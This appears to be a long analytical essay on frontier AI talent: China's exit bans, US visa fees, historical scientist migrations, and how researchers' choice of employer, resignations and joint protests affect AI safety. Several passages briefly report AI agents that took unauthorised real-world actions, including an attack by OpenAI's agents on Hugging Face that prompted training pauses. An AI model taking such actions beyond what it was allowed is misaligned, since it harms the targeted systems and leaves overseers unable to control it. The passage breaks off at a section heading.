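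Beijing went further with Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the deal, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. China blocked the purchase in April and ordered Meta to unwind it. Beijing gave no specific reasons, but many observers thought it wanted to keep Chinese engineers and technology out of American hands.

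Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so its founders are probably not the kind of key researchers who lead the largest training runs. The case still shows how much power a state can gain by keeping people in the country. A company can move its headquarters to Singapore in a few weeks, but a buyer has little use for it if its founders cannot leave Beijing. Even if the purchase is unwound, Meta's employees will keep what they have learned from Manus staff.

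In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. According to the report, which The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people by their importance to the country, and not just by their rank or employer. This is evidence that Beijing believes a small number of people set the pace of AI, but nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover or whether they are the right ones.

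In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that officials had already notified several people. The likely purpose is to give a travelling executive a reason to come home.

In July, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new exit rules as Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September. The rules let authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have violated rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the order sets no length for these bans and that people may get no warning. Bans for illegal acts abroad that endanger national security last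 from six months to three years after the person returns.

On paper, people fall under the order for breaking a rule and under the approval system for being valuable, but the difference may be small in practice. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that officials define national security so broadly that someone could easily face a ban without even the order's basic procedural protections (ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026). China's internet regulator insisted that the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers.

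The order is a public legal text, and no one disputes that Beijing blocked the Manus deal. The evidence for the approval system and its extension to families comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The 2025 travel advice and the ban on the Manus founders are also known only from newspaper reports.

### American visas for workers and stars

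The American government mostly controls who enters the country, rather than who leaves. In September 2025, President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for people still abroad. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers, and employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000 for one. There are 85,000 of these visas a year, so the fee was aimed at a group hundreds of times larger than the few hundred key researchers.

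A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas on 8 June 2026. The judge found that the fee was in effect a tax, and that the president's power to restrict entry does not let him impose one, according to The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A court in Washington had sided with the government in December 2025, and appeals are pending in both cases. Trump extended the fee for another year in September, but on 30 September a judge in California also blocked it because agencies had skipped the required rule-making, as The Straits Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's US$100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* reported. Courts were still blocking the fee at the end of November, but the immigration service intends to collect it if they stop.

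The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate fee of $103,265. It would apply to almost everyone who gets a new visa under the annual cap, including foreign graduates already in the country, and could take effect in March 2027.

The effect of such a fee depends on what the employer expects to earn from the hire. Spread over a three-year visa, a $100,000 fee adds a third to the cost of someone earning $100,000 a year, but less than a tenth for a junior research scientist earning $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic. For someone with Ruoming Pang's reported package of more than $200 million, it would add at most 0.05 percent. A recruiter told Business Insider, according to Business Today, that leading AI companies would regard the fee as "a rounding error" compared with losing the right researcher.

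Ordinary employers reacted very differently. Long Beach's school district needs special education teachers but will not recruit abroad while the $100,000 H-1B fee is uncertain, because it could not afford to pay it, according to *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026). The White House claims that H-1B requests for workers abroad fell by nearly 97 percent, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that more than 700 petitions still included the payment. The order lets officials exempt people, companies or industries when doing so serves the national interest.

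While the fee was in force, Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose to 59 in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI's rose to 63 from 20. Google's fell by 64 percent. These figures do not measure arrivals, and companies also file applications for people who already live in the United States and were exempt from the fee. Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing quickly, which may explain some of the increase. The fee did not stop them from using the programme, but it is unclear from these figures whether they paid it.

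The US government has replaced the random lottery for H-1B visas with one that favours higher-paid applicants, which may help AI companies hire researchers from abroad. Under the old system, an AI company offering $1 million a year had no better odds of getting a visa than an outsourcing firm paying a small fraction of that.

The EB-1A category is more closely aimed at people like the few hundred researchers. It offers permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability", including Olympic medallists as well as scientists. Its approval rate fell from 75 percent at the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 32 percent by mid-2026, according to Washington Post figures in The Daily Beast's *Denials Explode for Melania’s ‘Einstein Visa’ Under Trump*. About 5,200 people won approval in the first nine months of the fiscal year, down from almost 8,900 in the same period two years earlier.

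Petition approvals fell by 42 percent and the approval rate by 57 percent. If the rates and totals cover the same periods, officials decided over a third more petitions, so some of the fall in the rate may come from weaker applicants. The Post found no proof of an instruction to reject more people, and a shortage of immigration staff may also have contributed. A lawyer in Memphis complained that officials were "killing AI entrepreneurs", but he described only one client's case, that of a technology entrepreneur who had raised over $60 million. The figures don't show how many AI researchers applied. A frontier developer can usually find another visa for someone it badly wants, but a researcher who can't get permanent residence has less reason to stay.

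Rules on foreign students affect the later supply of researchers. After graduating, these students can work for one to three years through Optional Practical Training, and most H-1B applicants come from this scheme. In October 2026, the government proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for the scheme and $30,000 for a later extension. With the proposed H-1B fee included, a university and employer would together pay $203,265 for a science graduate who followed the usual path.

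O'Brien, who works at IFP, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, expects the training fees to nearly destroy the scheme. The fees would apply to people whose ability is still uncertain. A company will gladly pay $100,000 for someone who has led a large training run, but a university has little reason to pay it for a new graduate who may never lead one and whose success would earn the university nothing. Frontier developers could offer to reimburse universities for the students they want to hire, which would put smaller employers at a further disadvantage.

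The government also wanted to limit most foreign students to four years before they had to ask for more time, as NDTV Profit's *Good News For International Students In US* (2026) explains. The rule would have affected many doctoral students, but a judge suspended it the day before it was due to take effect in September and struck it down on 16 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US court scraps Trump rule setting fixed stays for foreign students* (2026).

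These measures are hard to reconcile with the White House's science and technology strategy of August 2026, which promises to strengthen the workforce by "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) points out that the 2025 National Security Strategy had said global talent undercuts American workers. The two positions are compatible if the government can admit top researchers and keep out everyone else. That might work for people who are already famous, but officials would also have to recognise future key researchers while they were still students.

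### When scientists moved in numbers

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scholars in 1933. They compared patents by American inventors in the emigrants' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the emigrants' fields. Because the emigrants might have chosen fields that were about to grow, they also used the earlier fields of all the dismissed chemists to predict which fields the emigrants would work in. They still found a substantial increase.

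The emigrants attracted new people into their fields but did little to make established American inventors more productive. This suggests that simple double counting can understate what a country gains. If each of the 15 people in the first example brings one more person up to their level, the gap grows to 105. But the pool of key researchers also grows, so the more a country gains this way, the less true the scarcity claim becomes.

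*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared German science departments that lost scientists to the dismissals with departments that lost buildings to wartime bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. This is good evidence that outstanding scientists are hard to replace, though the effect of losing a chemistry building in the 1940s is a poor guide to how much a modern data centre matters.

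After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs published less, and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

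The most likely reason for the difference is that mathematics jobs and journal pages were limited, whereas the American chemical industry could grow. Frontier AI resembles both fields, because companies can create jobs for anyone they want but their compute for experiments is limited. When a newcomer runs an experiment, a colleague has to give one up, so the company gains only the difference in value between their ideas. The country she left still loses her work, so her move changes the gap between the two countries by more than the value of that work but less than twice as much.

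In both episodes, thousands of scholars and scientists left because their state had expelled them or collapsed, and the effects took years to appear. A dozen well-paid AI researchers who move for better jobs might have much less effect, or might have a faster one if they bring a recipe their new employer can use immediately.

### Making it harder to leave

In a hypothetical group of 100 gifted Chinese graduates, without exit controls, 20 go abroad early in their careers, eight more leave after becoming well known, and five of the 28 eventually return. That leaves 77 in China. Exit controls stop the eight from leaving. But if the prospect of being trapped makes 25 leave early instead of 20, and only two return because they might not get out again, there are still 77. If the reaction is any stronger, the controls leave China with fewer graduates than it would have had without them.

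Bloomberg's reporters warned that China's exit controls may force ambitious engineers to choose between staying and going abroad earlier, but the approval system is too new for anyone to have measured this effect. American policy may weaken it, because high visa fees and suspicion of Chinese-born staff make the United States less attractive to graduates who want to leave China early.

Even if exit controls don't change how many researchers leave, they change who leaves. Someone who leaves at 35 may remember ten years of failed experiments, whereas a talented graduate who leaves at 22 has no secrets to take. Exit controls are therefore better at protecting know-how than at keeping talent. They protect know-how immediately, but the loss of people who leave early becomes serious only when they would have reached the top of their field. China may gain from the controls in a race that lasts three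 years, but could lose more than it gains in one that lasts 20.

Travel restrictions have another drawback, because researchers who stay at home learn less from foreigners. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the collapse of scientific contact between hostile countries during and after the First World War. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad published fewer papers in top journals than those who had relied on research from home. Chinese AI researchers can read foreign papers online the day they appear, so their loss should be smaller. But they miss conversations at conferences and visits to other laboratories, where they might hear about unpublished experiments.

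China also wants experienced researchers to come home, and exit controls make that harder. Before the controls, a researcher at an American company could take a job in Beijing and return to the United States if it disappointed her. Now she might be barred from leaving if she succeeds, and her family could face the same restriction. A Chinese company may have to pay her more to accept that risk, or let her work from Singapore, where an American rival could hire her more easily.

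Generous offers don't reliably attract the very best either. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) examines a Chinese government programme that offers young scientists abroad money and posts at home. Those who returned had been strong researchers, but as a group they fell short of the top. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The pattern may not hold for AI, because the programme covered academics in many sciences and AI companies can offer far more money. If it does, targeted offers will bring back many good researchers who do more at home than they would have abroad, but fewer of the people whose moves would count twice.

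## What one researcher's choice of employer does for safety

Visa rules and exit bans limit where researchers can work, but most key researchers still have several offers. Some of them want to use that choice to make the arrival of powerful AI less dangerous. Whether one researcher's choice can do that depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

### What the next-best person would have done

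Replaceability is the fraction of a person's contribution that the next-best available person would have made. If a researcher would contribute c in a job and her replaceability is r, then taking the job adds c(1 − r).

Suppose a safety researcher would do 10 units of useful work a year in a particular job. Her decision to take it adds 2 units if the next-best candidate would do 8, and 7 units if that candidate would do only 3. Similarly, if a capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, might do 10 units of harm by speeding up the race, her decision adds 2 or 7 units of harm. According to the scarcity claim, the next-best candidate is much less capable, so one person's choice can do more good and more harm, in this example 3.5 times as much.

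Scarcity can also turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose a researcher would add 10 units of speed to her company and, because she worries about accidents, 3 units of caution, and that a unit of each matters equally. If her replacement would add 9 units of speed and no caution, she adds 1 unit of speed and 3 of caution by taking the job, so her choice helps. If researchers like her are scarce and her replacement would add only 3 units of speed and no caution, she adds 7 units of speed and the same 3 of caution, so her choice does harm. A researcher who thinks she is one of the irreplaceable few therefore can't use the common defence that someone else would do the work anyway.

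When a researcher takes a job, her effect on safety depends partly on where the candidate she beat goes instead. If he joins a rival, he speeds it up, but if he joins a government testing institute, the public benefits. She rarely knows who he is, so she has to guess at most of her overall effect.

### The argument for joining the most careful developer

A researcher may expect someone to build powerful AI whatever she does and still care who builds it first. She could reason that key researchers affect which company leads, that a careful company will use its lead to work on safety, and that the company will still be careful when it makes the decisions that matter. If all three are true, she has a good reason to join the most careful frontier developer, even to work on capabilities.

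The scarcity claim supports the first premise, though one person's effect is usually small. Suppose a careful company and a less careful one each have 100 equally good key researchers, and speed depends only on the team. Each researcher accounts for 1 percent of a year's progress, or 3.65 days. If one moves to the careful company and neither company could find a substitute for her, the careful company gains 3.65 days over the year and the other loses as much, so the gap between them changes by about a week. If each company could have employed someone 80 percent as good in her place, the gap changes by about a day and a half.

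That week helps only if the careful company is far enough forward. If it is four weeks behind, her move cuts the gap to three, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model the leader can then be only three quarters as cautious as before if it is to stay ahead. If others follow her, the fourth move brings the two companies level and the eighth puts the careful one four weeks ahead. The first four moves tighten the race, so they help only if enough other people move too.

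OpenAI and Anthropic may already be close to level in capability. On the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the blogger Zvi wrote that the companies' newest flagship models matched on one capability index and that Anthropic's was three points ahead on another. If the two are level, a researcher who moves from either company to the other widens the gap, and the choice of employer mainly affects which company leads. Anthropic has a reputation as the more careful of the two.

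The second premise is weaker. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in September 2026 that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) explains their theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to gain a lead but only a weak reason to use it for extra testing, because each week of testing gives a less responsible company time to catch up.

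In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its scaling policy, which sets out when it will hold back (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A bigger lead could still make Anthropic more cautious, as the argument requires, but a researcher who helps it gain only a narrow lead may not bring about a pause.

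There is some evidence, however, that companies will pause even in a close race. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan reports that OpenAI then began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, so companies may be willing to stop for weeks but not to give up first place.

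The third premise, that the company stays careful, has to hold while the company grows very fast. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, a team becomes more than six times as large in two years, and its original members make up at most 16 percent of it, even if none leave. New kinds of jobs also bring new priorities. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that frontier developers are hiring more people to sell and support their products, so their mix of staff increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

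Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a different reason for doubt. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft law under which the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear an administration hostile to it, but objects that the draft would in practice let the company decide for itself when to stop. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the text, but Wiblin thinks the change falls short.

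Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, growth has not made the company's staff complacent. But even very concerned employees can still build the next model, and Marks himself said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building.

### The case against capabilities work at any frontier developer

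Coxon rejects the plan to win the race in order to make it safe. In the Turkish version of his statement, published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls it an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels. He argues that anyone who rushes the problem of making AI safe should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He thinks one does exist, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have made it easier for American developers to agree on a slower pace. He is less hopeful about a global race, and says avoiding one might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

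Coxon's argument is strongest if the scarcity claim is true. He urged researchers not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and a key researcher who withdraws her work does slow the race. If others can easily replace her, she gives up her salary and influence and the race continues at nearly the same speed. She might still refuse because she thinks the work is wrong, but that is a moral reason that doesn't depend on the effects of refusing.

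Advisers at 80,000 Hours take a position in between. Their review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says that such a job is the most useful thing some readers could do, but that some of the jobs might be extremely harmful. The advisers surveyed people they regard as experts, and they tell readers to judge both the role and the company and to be ready to leave. Koehler (2024) explains that they first published the review in 2023 and revised it in May 2024 because events since then had made them more concerned.

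Critics think this is too permissive. Some have asked why 80,000 Hours still advertises jobs, including capabilities jobs, at companies it accuses of endangering everyone. They argue that even the safety jobs mainly improve a company's image, and that young people who trust the job board will take its listings as recommendations. The advisers can reply that a job's effect depends on the role, so a rule against every job would also exclude the useful ones. This reply works better for safety research than for capabilities research, where the benefit usually depends on the researcher gaining influence later.

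A researcher who refuses capabilities work can still use her skills. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for staff at frontier developers, gives both as examples. Any estimate of how much a researcher's refusal helps safety therefore has to include what she would do instead. Refusing looks much better for someone with an offer from a testing institute than for someone who would retire.

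### The case for staying at a less careful company

A researcher who worries about safety may be hardest to replace at a company where few colleagues share her worries. Suppose a dangerous model is nearly ready for release. At a careful company, the chance of a delay might be 50 percent with her on the team and 45 percent with someone else in her job, since that person would probably object too. At a less careful company, the chances might be 15 percent and 5 percent. A delay is less likely at the second company, but her presence raises the chance by 10 percentage points there, compared with 5 at the first.

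This assumes that managers sometimes listen. In October 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a next-generation model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. The 80,000 Hours page for staff at frontier developers also credits OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. Wiblin thinks such pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. If he is right, the scarcity of researchers gives even a lone objector some protection, provided the company fears losing her.

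Evidence against staying also appeared in the same weeks. David Robinson, who was in charge of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's new models, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He complained that it sprinted from one launch to the next without the necessary care, and wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Few people were better placed to argue for caution inside the company, and he concluded that new rules would not be enough.

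An employer can also remove people who object. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wiblin says that OpenAI gave them different and weak explanations in simultaneous meetings, and later referred to a more serious breach of trust without saying what it was. The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. The facts are too unclear to show that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety.

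Someone who stays at a company to have influence later also keeps contributing to its work in the meantime. If she does capabilities work, the company gains her 7 units of speed every year, while her objection may never matter. 80,000 Hours adds that working at such a company might make it harder to think objectively about the risks. She could write down in advance what would make her leave, but she would still have to recognise when those conditions had been met.

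### When the most worried people leave

When researchers resign over safety, the share of worried researchers at the company usually falls. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried about safety. In one year, 15 of them resign, along with five of the other 70. Of the 80 who are left, 15 are very worried, or 19 percent instead of 30. If the company then hires 20 people, of whom only two are very worried, the share falls to 17 percent. Through this selection effect, the staff as a whole has become less worried although nobody has changed their mind.

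The next dispute over a release then starts with fewer people arguing for caution, and if they lose, more of them may leave. The industry keeps as many worried researchers as before if the 15 all join a more careful company, and has fewer if they leave the industry altogether. Even in the first case, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

When a company loses cautious researchers it can't replace, it becomes less careful but also slower, which is some compensation for the lost caution. If it can replace them within weeks, it loses their caution and works as fast as before. Resigning from a careless company is therefore a better idea if the scarcity claim is true, at least for the few hundred researchers it describes.

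OpenAI has lost safety-minded people in several waves. One group left and founded Anthropic in 2021 (Huamani, 2026). A small group can therefore leave one frontier developer and, with enough money, build another, which fits the premise that researchers shift the lead. The founders gave worried researchers a place to go, but they also added a strong competitor, and in the race model more competitors usually mean more danger. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed, so we can't infer whether their departure made the world safer.

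Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024. Both had worked on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, resigned in 2026, a few months before Robinson. Arab48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي" ويحذر من "ثقافة معتلة* (2026), which relays an Al Jazeera report, links several of the departures to disputes over how to weigh safety against commercial goals.

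The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in 2026 is weak evidence that the 2024 departures made OpenAI less safe. Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions in the real world, even though worried researchers had been joining Anthropic. Safety staff may also have left OpenAI because it was already becoming less careful, in which case their departure was as much a result of that change as a cause of it.

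Resignations also don't show how worried the remaining staff are. People who change jobs for money seldom publish an essay about it, and some who are afraid may stay and keep quiet. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

### What the flows between companies reveal

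At first sight, researchers seem to move mostly towards more cautious employers. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also kept 80 percent of its employees through their second year, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

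The figures come from LinkedIn profiles for 2023 and 2024. Part of the imbalance may reflect the companies' sizes. If one company has three times as many engineers as another and everyone is equally likely to switch, three people will move to the smaller company for each one who moves back. SignalFire expected some of the flow, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had many long-serving staff. It attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and the popularity of the Claude models among developers, but not to safety.

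Zeki's newer data cover 20,900 people at ten companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, but Meta (21 percent) and OpenAI (14 percent) together hired more of them. Current and former DeepMind staff blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to list. Many had also joined to do open-ended research and ended up building products.

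Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that compute, influence, technical freedom and ideological differences can matter as much to researchers as money. But a source told Axios that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. This matters to the argument for joining the most careful company, because a researcher who joins Anthropic to support its caution can't tell how many of her colleagues joined for its shares, and there will probably be more of them as the company becomes more successful.

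### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, acted on that argument himself. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because it had a reputation for being more careful, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He resigned on 8 September, after four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His complaint was therefore a prediction about the second and third premises.

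He gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could have given him a motive to damage its main competitor. But he criticised both companies, and Zvi reports that he later pledged to donate his equity.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Marks also agreed publicly, and neither man resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development, and within days Amodei called for a slower pace, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that Coxon told a New York City Council hearing on 5 October that some kind of slowdown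 at the frontier might be necessary.

It is hard to say how much of this he caused. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after his post, which the chief executives' statements then increased. But the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry in July, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned. OpenAI also announced a major mathematical result on the day of his post. Coxon may have brought forward a debate that was about to happen anyway.

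Gizmodo pointed out that he had revealed no secrets, as he acknowledged. Forlini (2026) complained that he did not say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since he mentioned agreements between American developers and a possible ban, but he gave no details of how either would work.

Coxon's absence probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, since he had been there for only four months and, by Zeki's count, the company hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025. People listened to him because he had trained models at both companies and could describe what his colleagues believed. A researcher can provide that kind of account even if she is easy to replace. Scarcity does not explain the size of the reaction either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Leike, with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in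 2023, and with Sharma, a researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. None of the three drew a comparable response, though Hinton and Leike were far more prominent scientists. A researcher who resigns in public to change the race will probably get a reaction more like Sharma's than Coxon's.

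## Joint threats to leave and refusals to work

When one researcher resigns over safety, her employer can usually carry on as before. If fifty researchers threaten to leave together unless the company postpones a release, it may prefer to postpone, and the researchers can then stay and argue about the next decision.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers may never learn why someone left, while staff who complain can explain exactly what they want. Managers can ignore complaints, but they take them more seriously when they believe the people complaining might leave. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful partly because the people who care most are often the first to leave, and loyalty keeps them in place for longer.

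Refusing to work falls between exit and voice. Hirschman put boycotts there too, because customers who boycott a seller stop buying but promise to come back if it changes. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, tried refusing on her own. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working in April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, by taking sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, while the contract was still in place.

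### What makes a threat work

A company has reason to give in when it expects to lose more from the departures than from the concession. The expected loss from departures depends on how many people would actually leave and how quickly the company could replace them.

Suppose each key researcher does work worth $100 million a year to a company, and twenty of them threaten to leave unless it postpones a release by two months. The delay would cost the company $400 million. If the researchers left, it would need a year to find equally good replacements, and other staff could do 40 percent of their work until then. Losing them would therefore cost 20 × $100 million × 0.6, or $1.2 billion. If the company thinks there is an even chance that they would leave, its expected loss from refusing is $600 million, so it postpones the release. If it thinks the chance is below one in three, it refuses. If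 it could replace them in four months, losing them would cost only $400 million, and it would gain nothing by postponing the release even if it were certain they would leave.

The twenty researchers also have to stay united. The company could pay ten of them $5 million each to stay, which would cost $50 million and halve the expected loss to $300 million. The total of $350 million is $50 million less than the cost of postponing. Researchers can make this harder with a conditional pledge, in which each promises to leave only if, say, fifteen others do. No one then risks resigning alone, but each researcher the company pays to stay may release the others from their promise.

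The example leaves out two things. Researchers who leave may also strengthen a competitor, so these figures understate the value of the threat. But a company that gives in once may expect another demand a month later, and it may accept a loss now to discourage the next group.

### Why fifty people organise more easily than five thousand

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who want the same thing often fail to work for it together. If everyone benefits from a concession whether or not they helped win it, each person is tempted to let others take the risk. The temptation is stronger in larger groups, because each member makes less difference to the outcome.

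Suppose a concession is worth $1 million to each researcher, in money or peace of mind, and joining the threat carries a career risk equivalent to losing $10,000. Suppose also that the chance of success equals the share of the group that joins. In a group of 50, each person who joins raises that chance by 2 percentage points, which is worth $20,000 to her, so she joins. In a group of 5,000, she would raise it by only 0.02 points, which is worth $200, so she leaves the risk to others.

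In a group of 300, joining is worth about $3,300 to her, which is still too little. A few hundred researchers spread across the industry may therefore find it hard to act together if each thinks only of herself. A threat against one company is easier because it needs only the 50 or so who work there, and they know one another and can see who is wavering. In a small team, the good opinion of colleagues can be what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that reaches only those who join or only those who don't.

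Offers from competitors reduce the career risk of leaving. A researcher who could start a similar job next month loses little by quitting, and her employer knows it. Most employees who sign a protest letter have no such offer, so their employer can more safely assume that they will stay.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Google let the contract expire and published principles on the use of AI, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*.

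The 4,000 employees made up about 5% of the staff at Google's parent company, and most were surely not key researchers. They won partly because conceding cost Google little. Press reports at the time put the contract at around $9 million, a small sum for a company of Google's size, even if it hoped for more military work later.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter urging their own companies to insist on the same guarantees. They argued that officials were playing the companies off against one another, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (The News International, *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*). The letter eventually had nearly 1,000 signatures, according to Clubic. OpenAI reached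 a deal that left it in control of its own safety measures.

In April, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a request for the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Google signed its contract with the Pentagon the same day and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

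Google had much more to lose by refusing than in 2018. Such deals were worth up to $200 million each, and the Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could expect the Pentagon to get AI elsewhere, and staff who objected had fewer places to go.

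Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed his proposal to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate, but he left when Google accepted weaker restrictions than OpenAI had. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A union could help them organise a joint refusal to work, rather than one person taking sick leave.

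### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

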